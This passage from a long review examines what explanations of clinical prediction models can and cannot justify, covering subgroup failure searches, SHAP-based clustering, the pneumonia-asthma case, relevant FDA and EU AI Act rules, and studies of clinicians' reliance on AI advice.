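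Across three findings and three outside collections, AUROC was lower on the outliers than on the full test set in seven of the nine cases and higher in the other two. On the Stanford images, performance on the outliers was about the same as on the other clusters. An unusual frequency curve may therefore be a useful warning that an image differs from the training data, and a hospital can compute it without knowing the diagnosis, but it does not identify a type of patient. Halimi and colleagues also picked the worst group using the same images on which they measured its AUROC, which exaggerates the failure.

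### Searching patient records

An algorithm can search for failing subgroups by combining characteristics already named in patient records. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, did this for a model that predicts whether hospital patients will deteriorate. They used 60,998 hospital stays and 91 characteristics, including diagnoses, age and time of admission.

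AFISP first estimates how large the model's error tends to be for patients with given characteristics and selects the 10% of stays with the highest estimated error. A second algorithm then looks for short rules that distinguish these stays from the rest, and it found 13 groups. The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall but 0.81 for the 562 patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease. Unlike with a cluster, a doctor can see immediately which patients such a rule covers.

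An exhaustive search of all 34,716 combinations of up to two characteristics flagged 748 groups, many of them overlapping. In simulations, exhaustive search found a planted failure 95% of the time, compared with 83% for AFISP. But someone would have to review all 748 groups, and the search becomes impractical as the number of characteristics grows.

### Clustering patients by their explanations

If patients are clustered by the raw values in their records, the values have different units, and inputs that are irrelevant to the prediction count as much as important ones. SHAP values solve both problems because they all measure a contribution to the model's output and are usually close to zero for inputs the model hardly uses. Lundberg and colleagues therefore clustered people in their mortality study by SHAP values, which produced groups with similar predicted risks for similar reasons. Clustering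 by attributions also works for signals such as ECGs, where it identified subtypes of infarction.

*SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2025) describes the method in five steps: train a model, compute SHAP values for held-out patients, reduce the values to two dimensions for plotting, cluster them, and examine what each cluster has in common. In a simulation, cases belonged to one class if two inputs had opposite signs. The raw data showed no clusters, but the SHAP values separated cases in which the first input was positive from those in which the second was positive.

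They also applied the method to 2,422 people in the Alzheimer's study described earlier. Two clusters had almost identical average predictions of Alzheimer's disease for different reasons. In one, the interview-based dementia rating contributed 1.91 to the output and a short cognitive test contributed 0.22. In the other, they contributed 0.57 and 1.21. Lin and Fukuyama suggest the best treatment may differ between the clusters, but the clusters only show which test influenced the model more.

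A model can have very different error rates on patients whose explanations are the same. Suppose it flags 100 patients for pneumothorax because each has a chest drain. In 60 of them the lung is still collapsed, so the model is right. In the other 40 the lung has re-expanded but the drain is still in place, so the model is wrong. Clustering the 100 nearly identical explanations cannot separate the correct predictions from the errors, because SHAP values describe the prediction, not the true diagnosis.

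Researchers therefore have to measure the error in each cluster separately. *ExplaineR* (Zargari Marandi, 2024) provides software that clusters SHAP values and counts the correct and incorrect predictions in each cluster. Zargari Marandi expects three typical clusters, with high, low and uncertain predictions. The uncertain cluster will usually contain more errors, but perhaps only because its predictions are close to the decision threshold.

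### Six groups of patients with sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. In *Prediction-guided clustering for sepsis phenotyping*, Hilders, Lijović and colleagues (2026) looked for subtypes of sepsis among intensive care patients in Amsterdam. They clustered a network's internal summary of each patient instead of the attributions. The network had learned to predict death within 90 days, the remaining length of stay, and the need for a ventilator or dialysis. It updated its summary every four hours, so patients could move between groups.

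K-means produced six groups, with 90-day mortality ranging from 8.8% to 80.4%. The researchers then used integrated gradients to find which inputs had shaped the summaries. In the group with the highest mortality, the patient's weight was missing four times as often as in the whole dataset, but this had little effect on the summaries, while low platelet counts had a large effect. Comparing the groups' raw data would not have revealed this difference in influence.

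The mortality figures are less reliable than they appear because they are calculated from four-hour periods instead of patients. The clustering used 23,616 periods from only 231 admissions. The 8.8% is 60 of 682 periods. Those 60 periods add up to ten days, so a single patient who died could account for all of them. When Hilders and colleagues repeated the clustering on a US database, four of the six Amsterdam groups had approximate counterparts. The highest mortality in the US data was 42.7%.

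Groups can also differ in mortality without differing in the model's error. A model that predicted a 9% risk for one group and 80% for the other would be accurate for both. Hilders and colleagues report the network's accuracy only for all patients together, so the study does not show whether the network fails in any of the six groups.

### Explaining the error instead of the prediction

If the true outcome is known, SHAP can also divide a model's error on each case among its inputs. A negative value means that the input reduced the error, and a positive value means that it increased the error. Lundberg and colleagues plotted these values over time to monitor a model, whereas SAGE averages them over a whole dataset.

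One model used 2,185 inputs to predict how long hospital procedures would take. The data covered 147,000 procedures. The model was trained on the first year, and its use was simulated over the next three. Two thirds of the way through the data, the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 were deliberately swapped. The swap was not visible in the model's total error, but the plot for the room 6 input showed clearly when it began.

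For example, suppose the average squared error is 2,500, and 20 of every 1,000 procedures take place in room 6. Knowing the room normally lowers the squared error of those 20 procedures by 400 each, but after the swap it raises it by 400. The average over all 1,000 procedures rises by 20 × 800 / 1,000 = 16, or 0.6%, which would be too small to distinguish from normal variation, but the value in the plot for room 6 jumps from −400 to +400.

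The method also revealed two problems that nobody had introduced deliberately. The error attributed to general anaesthesia rose sharply for a while because of a temporary fault in the electronic records. The input for atrial fibrillation gradually went from improving predictions to worsening them, because new technology and staffing had changed how long a procedure for treating the condition took.

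These plots show which input to investigate, and often which patients, since someone can look up the procedures with the highest values. They can't reveal a failure until the true outcomes are known. The length of a procedure is known the same day, but confirming a missed cancer can take years.

### Small groups and many comparisons

Once a search has found a suspicious group, the number of patients in it limits what anyone can conclude. The hip fracture network's sensitivity of 90.0% for 38 subtle fractures corresponds to about 34 detected. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval for a proportion *p* among *n* patients of

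[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

The network detected 34 of 38 subtle fractures, which gives an interval for sensitivity of about 0.76 to 0.96. It might therefore miss anywhere from one subtle fracture in 25 to nearly one in four. The whole interval lies below the overall sensitivity of 0.981, so the weakness is probably real even though its size is uncertain. Narrowing the interval to about 5 percentage points on either side would take roughly 140 subtle fractures. Only 6% of hip fractures are subtle, so a hospital would need around 2,300 hip fractures to collect that many.

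Searching many groups can also make a model appear to fail in some of them by chance. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 90% in each of 20 groups of 38 patients. It will typically miss seven or eight patients in the worst group, which gives an apparent sensitivity of about 80%. If researchers tested all 34,716 combinations in the study by Subbaswamy and colleagues at the usual 5% level, they could expect about 1,700 false alarms even if the model worked equally well for everyone.

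The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared nine types of hip fracture. The correction widens the interval for subtle fractures to between 0.69 and 0.97, still below 0.981. For 34,716 tests, the threshold would fall to about 0.0000014, and a difference could pass only if it were very large or the group were very large.

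A correction works only if the original P values are right. Subbaswamy and colleagues used a related correction and reported P values below 0.0001 for all 13 groups when comparing each group's AUROC with a minimum acceptable value of 0.944. But the confidence interval for one group, 0.90 to 0.95, includes that minimum. Their test probably treated 100 resamples of the same patients as independent evidence.

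### Confirming a failure on new patients

The most convincing check is to test whether the model also fails on the group among patients who played no part in training or in the search. Before looking at the new results, researchers need to fix the rule that defines the group, the measure of accuracy and the threshold for flagging a patient. They should test only a few groups and correct for the number tested. All images from one patient must stay on the same side of the split, so that no patient used in training or the search also appears in the test.

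The rule that defines a subgroup must not use the true diagnosis or the model's prediction. A group defined as "ill patients with low scores" will have poor sensitivity in any dataset, so finding poor sensitivity again in new data is not evidence of a failing subgroup. Domino's original sorting uses both, so its slices need a new definition, such as "pneumothorax without a drain", before anyone can test them fairly. Bissoto and colleagues used separate images and a Bonferroni correction, but their groups still depended partly on the model's predictions.

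Experts should also check the labels in the new data, because wrong labels can make a group appear to fail. Patients from another hospital provide a stronger test, though a failure that does not recur there may still be real at the first hospital, for example if a particular scanner causes it. Subbaswamy and colleagues could not make this comparison because their data came from only one hospital network. Researchers should report the group's accuracy on the new data, whatever it is, rather than its accuracy in the search, which is likely to be too low because they chose the group for its poor result.

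## What can each level of explanation justify to a clinician?

Confirming that a model fails in some subgroup takes labelled patients, time and careful statistical analysis. Producing an explanation takes very little effort by comparison, because software can display one beside every prediction. Clinicians may be tempted to treat an explanation as evidence that a prediction is right, that a treatment will help, that a model suits their patients or that a pattern is real biology. The asthma case mentioned earlier shows that an accurate explanation can justify one decision and make another dangerous.

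### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a US project trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying.

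The rule was true of the data, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining without the asthma input, but they had no good way to find other dangerous patterns in the networks. They therefore decided to use only readable models on patients, such as logistic regression, where they could change the weight for asthma.

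Caruana and colleagues later used one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, to train an additive model with a curve for each of 46 inputs and ten terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. This model also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and anyone looking at the asthma curve could see that.

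The curve justified correcting the model. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the overall level of risk about right. Of these patients, 10.9% died, so if the asthma term were −0.3 on the log-odds scale and a patient's other terms cancelled out, the predicted risk would be 8.3%. Deleting the asthma term would raise the prediction to 10.9%, and changing the term to +0.3 would raise it to 14.1%. A clinician could tell from the curve that −0.3 would be wrong for deciding which patients to send home, but couldn't tell from it what the value should be.

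*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents software for editing such models, describes its own correction of the asthma term as conservative, because asthma should arguably raise the risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) discusses a different repair, adding an input that is highly correlated with asthma and retraining the model. Asthma by itself would then probably raise the predicted risk. A record of how intensively each patient was treated would be an obvious candidate for that input, but a doctor needs the prediction before choosing the treatment, and the data probably contain few asthmatic patients who stayed at home.

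The curve did not justify treating asthmatic patients as low-risk. Suppose 8% of them die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. A prediction of 8% is accurate for patients who get intensive care, but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs the 25%. Test data from the same hospitals cannot expose the problem, because the asthmatic patients in it also got intensive care. The corrected model might score slightly worse on such data, although it would be safer to use.

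Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, but they recommend investigating how these patients were treated before editing either term.

### Is this prediction right?

A clinician can check a predicted risk of death only across many patients, because each patient either dies or survives. If the model is calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk die. Like accuracy, calibration can be good overall but poor in a subgroup. Suppose 1,000 patients are given a 20% risk and 200 of them die, as predicted. If 50 of the 100 patients with kidney failure die, the model has underestimated their risk, which is 50%, and slightly overestimated the risk for everyone else, which is 17%.

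No explanation supplies these figures or takes account of how common the disease is. If a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, then 69% of the patients it flags have the disease in a clinic where 20% of all patients have it. In a screening programme where 2% have it, only 16% of flagged patients do. Two flagged patients, one from each setting, could receive exactly the same explanation.

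A patient-level explanation is more useful for finding a reason to doubt a prediction than a reason to trust it. If a mistyped lactate value or a chest drain produced most of the score, the clinician has good reason to set the prediction aside. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues argue in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020) that explanations can help this way when a clinician disagrees with a model's prediction. They expect this to work mostly for systematic errors, such as those affecting a type of patient missing from the training data. Random errors are much harder to spot.

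A clinician can use a dataset-level ranking to decide which inputs to verify first, and can compare a patient's explanation with the disease-level one to see whether the model is relying on its usual inputs for that disease. An unusual explanation is a reason to look again, though it may be appropriate for a patient with an atypical form of the disease.

### Will this treatment help?

Caruana and colleagues trained a second additive model on 195,901 hospital patients to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. For one patient, whose predicted risk was 93%, the six largest contributions came from three drugs used in chemotherapy, two steroids and the anti-nausea drug ondansetron. Together these six terms multiply the odds of readmission by about 4.7. Caruana and colleagues write that they triple the odds, but this does not match their own figures.

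This explanation is exact because the model is a sum of its terms, but it doesn't justify withholding ondansetron, which would only make the patient feel sick. Caruana and colleagues read the list as a sign that the cancer may not be responding to aggressive chemotherapy. They stress that the model is not causal and that experts have to infer the reasons behind its associations.

A prediction model estimates

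P(death | the patient's data),

while a treatment decision requires a comparison between

P(death | the patient's data, if treated) and P(death | the patient's data, if not treated).

Changing an input and rerunning the model gives the predicted risk for a different patient. In the two-input model of 30-day mortality, normal lactate greatly lowers the predicted risk, but a drug that lowered lactate without treating its cause might not save anyone.

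Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but they accept this limit. They write that an explanation of a model has a causal interpretation only if the model itself is causal. Estimating a treatment's effect requires a randomised trial, or observational data together with defensible assumptions about why some patients received the treatment and others did not. Explanations at any level can suggest a treatment worth testing. Even a good trial mainly gives an average effect, and Grote (2023) points out in *The Allure of Simplicity* that using such averages to find the best treatment for one patient is a separate problem.

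### Is the model fit for these patients?

Dataset-level explanations are most useful here, because they can show, before anyone tests a model, that it will not work. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, meaning that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues investigated the strange shape of the heart rate curve and found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A hospital whose monitors record every heart rate would mostly give this model values that were absent from its training data.

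The model also predicted a lower risk for patients who had not had a test for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, probably because doctors tend not to order it for people who look healthy. In a hospital that tests everyone, the model would lose this clue.

Disease-level explanations can expose a model's reliance on shortcuts such as chest drains. Grote cites a study of networks that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays. Many were accurate but relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

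A model can pass all these checks and still be unfit for use. Grote also describes a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its development. In Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the system could not grade. Explanations of its earlier predictions would not have revealed this problem. A hospital has to measure sensitivity, specificity and calibration on its own patients, including subgroups of concern, and repeat this as equipment and patients change.

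*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on the written reasoning of language models, makes the same distinction. Clinicians should ideally know which cases a tool is more likely to get wrong, and they learn this by measuring its performance, not by reading its explanations. Showing that the tool improves patients' health also requires comparing patients treated with its help to those treated without it.

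### Is the pattern real biology?

In the pneumonia model, the risk attributed to age was flat up to 50 and then rose, with small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jumps could be accidents of the training data or could reflect other factors that change at the same ages. People in the 1990s often retired at around 65, which may have changed their insurance and how soon they saw a doctor. Doctors may also have treated patients over 85 differently. In either case, the jump would be real but unrelated to the biology of pneumonia.

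Caruana and colleagues suggest retraining on other samples of patients to see whether the jump at 86 persists. That would help rule out chance, but a jump caused by doctors' habits would persist too. To separate biology from care, researchers would need data on treatment and insurance, and then experiments or a causal analysis. *Interpretability, Then What?* shows a model with a similar jump, in which the predicted probability of death rises by 4.89% between ages 86 and 87. The paper's software can replace the curve between 81 and 87 with a straight line. This edit may make the model safer, but it is a judgement about what the curve should look like and adds no evidence about ageing.

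Disease-level maps of ECGs and brain scans have the same limits. A map that differs from textbook descriptions of the disease could reflect a discovery, a shortcut the model learned or a fault in the attribution method. Grote notes that incomplete medical knowledge often makes these hard to tell apart.

| Claim | Patient level | Disease level | Dataset level | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
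| This prediction is right | Can reveal a wrong or irrelevant input | Shows whether the model is treating the patient in its usual way | Shows which inputs to verify first | Accuracy and calibration in similar patients; independent clinical findings |
| This treatment will help | Shows how the prediction would change, not the patient's outcome | Can suggest a treatment to study | Can suggest a treatment to study | A randomised trial or a sound causal analysis |
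| This model is fit for my patients | Can expose single failures to report | Can expose a shortcut for one diagnosis | Can expose inputs that the hospital records differently | Local testing by subgroup, monitoring, and a study of patients' outcomes |
| This pattern is real biology | Very little | Can suggest a hypothesis about the disease | Can suggest a hypothesis about risk factors | Replication, data on treatment, and experiments or causal analysis |

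### Three invalid steps

**From a plausible explanation to a correct prediction.** A plausible explanation supports a prediction only if wrong predictions come with plausible explanations less often than right ones do:

odds of being right after seeing the explanation = odds before × P(plausible | right) / P(plausible | wrong)

Suppose 80% of a model's predictions are right, and 90% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones have plausible explanations. A plausible explanation then raises the probability that the prediction is right from 80% to 81%, while an implausible one lowers it to 73%. This is why explanations are more useful for raising doubts about a prediction than for confirming it. A developer could measure these rates for a particular product, and without them a clinician cannot know how much reassurance to take from a plausible explanation. *Scientific Explanations in Health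 Sciences* (2026) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations may create misplaced confidence.

A disease-level explanation may not apply to a particular patient. Suppose a network flags 1,000 patients for left bundle branch block, 950 of them mainly because of lead V1 and 50 because of something else. If 2% of the first group and 40% of the second are false alarms, the groups contain 19 and 20 false alarms respectively. The model therefore relied mainly on V1 for 95% of the flagged patients, but for fewer than half of the false alarms. Since the software can compute an explanation for each patient, a clinician should look at the one for the patient in question.

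A model's dataset-level curve for asthma cannot measure how much more dangerous asthma makes pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues note that adding or removing inputs and retraining would change the curves for some of the remaining inputs, but asthma's effect on pneumonia cannot depend on which other columns a hospital includes in its table.

### Are patient-level explanations a false hope?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that explanations can usefully describe how a model behaves in general but should not be relied on for individual decisions. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for one patient, so they rely on unwarranted intuition. If a heat map highlights part of a lung, the viewer still has to guess what the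 model detected there. Ghassemi and her co-authors recommend thorough validation instead.

Ghassemi had made a similar case in a 2020 talk, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. She argued that explanations can lead doctors to trust a model too much, and that doctors need to know when the model is likely to be wrong, for instance because of the population it was trained on. In her view, the use of explanations is to help auditors find a model's flaws and biases.

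Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mostly to images, where a single pixel has no meaning. If an explanation of a prediction from health records singles out body mass index and glucose, a clinician can judge whether that is sensible. The clinician can also report anything odd, which may uncover a fault that affects many patients. This is a good answer for inputs with a clear meaning, but the pneumonia data show that explanations of tabular data can also mislead. "Blood urea nitrogen lowered the risk" looks like a reassuring test result, but the test may never have been done.

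Amann and colleagues take the opposite position to Ghassemi. They conclude that leaving out explanations threatens core ethical values in medicine, and they argue from four principles of medical ethics:

- **Autonomy.** Patients cannot give informed consent, or check that a model's goals match their own, if nobody can tell them how it reaches its recommendations. A model built to maximise survival may not suit a patient who mainly wants less suffering.
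- **Beneficence.** Doctors can adapt a recommendation to a patient only if they understand what lies behind it.
- **Non-maleficence.** Withholding an available explanation weakens a doctor's ability to catch errors.
- **Justice.** Explanations can help reveal bias against a group of patients.

The argument about justice is mainly an argument for disease-level and dataset-level explanations, which Ghassemi also supports. The arguments about doctors' judgement depend on patient-level explanations being faithful, and many are not. Amann and colleagues also weaken their case by comparing AI to laboratory tests, which doctors use every day even though they know only in general how the tests work and cannot explain an individual result. They accept that general explanations might be enough for some uses of AI, depending on the risk, but think that others will require explanations of single predictions.

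Doctors use drugs whose mechanisms nobody understands, provided that trials have shown they work, and the philosopher Alex John London argues that AI should meet the same standard. Grote, who calls this view reliabilism, credits it with directing attention to patients' outcomes but raises three objections. A drug's effect often carries over from a trial to ordinary practice, whereas a model's accuracy can drop at another hospital in the same city. Good average performance does not guarantee a reliable prediction for one patient. And doctors who have only a model's track record can do little but defer to the model.

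Grote prefers models that are readable by design. For images, this usually means a neural network with some readable parts, such as one that compares a breast lesion with typical examples. In the study Grote discusses, radiologists had an AUROC of 0.91, about 0.07 higher than the network's. Grote describes this as close, but that difference could mean many missed cancers. He acknowledges that nobody knows how the network compares with an unrestricted one, and that his case against a trade-off between accuracy and readability is empirical, so new models could refute it.

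Grote's first objection also weakens London's argument less than it seems to, because readable models can fail at a new hospital too. Readable and opaque models therefore both need local testing, and Grote himself says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to generalise.

The pneumonia project is a better argument for readability. The asthma pattern would have scored well in tests on past patients, and a trial could have exposed it only by putting asthmatic patients at risk. Cinà and colleagues argue more generally that developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial. They see no need to choose between explanations and trials, because a thorough evaluation should happen in any case. The evidence favours them on this point, but Ghassemi's warning holds for the clinician who wants reassurance about one prediction.

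Patient-level explanations may have a smaller role in newer systems. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy for clinical AI, from providing information to managing care adaptively. At the top two levels, a system can act without a clinician approving each case, so nobody reads an explanation before it acts. Liu and Liu propose tying a system's authority to evidence from the specific setting where it is used.

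### What the rules required in December 2026

US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets the exemption in the current version of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria. The fourth is that it must enable a health professional to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when making a decision about a patient.

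The FDA's advice on this criterion covers two levels. At the dataset level, according to the law firm Frier Levitt, the software or its labelling should identify the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. At the patient level, according to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the software should provide relevant information about the patient and point out what is known and unknown. A developer could follow this advice without computing any feature attributions, and a chart of SHAP values alone would not satisfy it.

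The exemption is narrow. According to the training organisation CITI Program, software that analyses medical images or patterns in signals is likely to count as a device under the first criterion. Most of the ECG and X-ray models described so far would therefore need to meet the rules for devices, however good their explanations were. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that software for time-critical decisions may also fail the fourth criterion, and that the FDA has not clarified which decisions are time-critical. A tool that fails a criterion can still reach the market as a regulated device.

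In the European Union, three articles of the AI Act matter most:

- **Article 13** contains the transparency requirement for high-risk systems mentioned earlier. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. They must also describe any features that help explain its output.
- **Article 14** requires human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it.
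- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision.

Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The law firm CMS lists medical devices among these products.

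Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III. These include systems for triaging emergency patients, but not a diagnostic model that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. Article 86 appears to apply already. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the obligations in Chapter III, which does not contain Article 86. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so the right's practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain.

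In the United States, a 2024 federal rule known as HTI-1 also requires developers of certified electronic health record systems to give users access to standard information, called source attributes, about the predictive tools the developers supply. This information covers each tool's purpose, training data, validation, accuracy and fairness. The requirement took effect in January 2025, but the federal health IT office proposed removing it that December. Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts with suppliers.

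| Rule | What it requires about one patient | What it requires about the model as a whole | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance, fourth criterion | Relevant patient information, with what is known and unknown | Intended use, population, inputs, development and validation | Current version from January 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information for interpreting an output | Accuracy, limitations and, when appropriate, performance by group | August 2028 for medical devices |
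| AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to interpret and override an output | Understanding of the system's limits | August 2028 for medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the decision and the system's role in it | Nothing | Apparently August 2026, for Annex III systems only |
| HTI-1 | Nothing | Purpose, training data, validation, accuracy and fairness | January 2025; removal proposed in December 2025 |

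None of these rules specifically requires a disease-level explanation. A cardiology department that wants to know what a model relies on for left bundle branch block has to ask the developer or compute the explanation itself.

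## Do explanations help clinicians make better decisions?

Only experiments can show whether an explanation that could help clinicians in principle does so in practice. The results seem contradictory at first, partly because the experiments measure different outcomes: trust, satisfaction, agreement with the model and correct decisions.

### Four outcomes that can move apart

Researchers usually measure trust and satisfaction with questionnaires. Trust is how willing clinicians say they are to rely on a model, and satisfaction is how much they like its explanations. Agreement is the share of cases in which the clinician's final decision matches the model's output. A decision is correct if it matches the true diagnosis, regardless of the model's output.

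Suppose a model gives yes-or-no diagnoses for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Clinicians over-rely on the model when they follow its wrong diagnoses and under-rely on it when they reject its correct ones. The table compares two imaginary explanations with the prediction alone.

| What the clinician sees | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Agreement | Correct decisions |
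|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 68 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 76% | 80% |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 88% | 76% |
| Informative explanation | 74 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 78% | 90% |

The persuasive explanation raises agreement by 12 percentage points but lowers the share of correct decisions by 4 points. The informative explanation hardly changes agreement but raises the share of correct decisions by 10 points, because the clinician can tell good advice from bad. Someone who measured only agreement would wrongly choose the persuasive explanation.

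Real studies also show that one of these outcomes can improve while another does not. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports better screening with AI support. But participants trusted the Centor score, a simple clinical checklist, more (an average rating of 4.95) than they trusted the AI when it listed each input's contribution (4.62) or its performance figures (4.65). In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues studied clinicians estimating the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Explanations raised the clinicians' confidence but not their trust or reliance, and some clinicians did worse with explanations than without.

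Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that even accuracy on the model's own task is too narrow a measure, because it often doesn't show when the AI is useful to clinicians. A model that predicts sepsis correctly may add little if the doctor has already started treatment. Whether decisions are correct is still the best of the four measures, and the one most trials now report.

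### A deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in an online survey. Each viewed nine vignettes, or short case descriptions, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

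Six of the vignettes came with an AI prediction, some from a standard model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also receive explanations, which highlighted parts of the chest X-ray, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. Without AI, clinicians made the correct diagnosis 73.0% of the time.

| AI support | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
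|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction alone | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction alone | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanation added only 1.5 of the 4.4 points and the prediction added the rest, although summaries often quote the full 4.4 as the benefit of explanations. With the biased model, explanations reduced the loss by about 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and clinicians still did much worse than they would have without AI.

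Clinicians can use an explanation to guard against a biased model only if they recognise that the highlighted region is irrelevant and then reject the prediction. Most clinicians in this study evidently failed to do at least one of these. They saw the X-ray heat maps only briefly, in a survey, so training or clearer explanations might work better.

### How much does an explanation add to a prediction?

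Several other studies separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not significant, and it could have come from practice or another look at the scan, because the surgeons went through the three conditions in that order.

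*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) reports a similar result for glaucoma. Participants' mean accuracy was 51% when they worked alone and higher with AI predictions, but adding either of two kinds of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. The AI was right in 80% of cases, more often than the participants it was helping. The type of support affected how often participants followed wrong advice, but this evidence is weak because each condition had only five patients and one wrong recommendation.

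A non-significant result does not show that explanations have no effect. Researchers would need about 6,000 independent decisions in each of two separate groups to reliably detect an increase in accuracy from 80% to 82%. They would need fewer if the same clinicians read the same cases with and without explanations, but most studies are still too small to detect such a modest benefit. The imaging review also rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

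### Brain scans and under-reliance

A trial with brain scans gives the best evidence that explanations can help. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 participants from 10 countries read the same 50 head CT scans in three separate sessions and decide whether there was bleeding inside the skull. Participants read the scans once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan.

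Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice. Annotations reduced this under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. One likely reason is that an annotation shows radiologists where to look, so they can check for blood themselves instead of relying on the AI's advice alone.

The final version of the study appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, and that the AI was right in 80% of cases. Compared with no AI, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, which would, for example, raise a reader's accuracy from 80% to 88%. Reading was not significantly faster.

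The figure of 1.84 overstates the effect of annotations in practice because it also includes the effect of the prediction and leaves out the fifth of cases in which the advice was wrong.

Under-reliance on AI is common elsewhere too. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) covers more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including ECGs and knee MRI. Participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's. Average accuracy then rose by only 2 percentage points, and failing to use good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice.

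Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. They found that radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and mistakenly treated them as independent of their own judgement, when both draw on much of the same information. If a radiologist's suspicion of pneumonia and a model's prediction of it are based on the same shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were based on different signs.

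Under-reliance can do more harm than over-reliance, partly because a good model gives far more correct advice than wrong advice. If a model is right 80% of the time, clinicians have four chances to reject correct advice for every chance to accept wrong advice. Over-reliance is the greater danger when the model is biased, like the one in the vignette study.

### Skin disease and persuasive text

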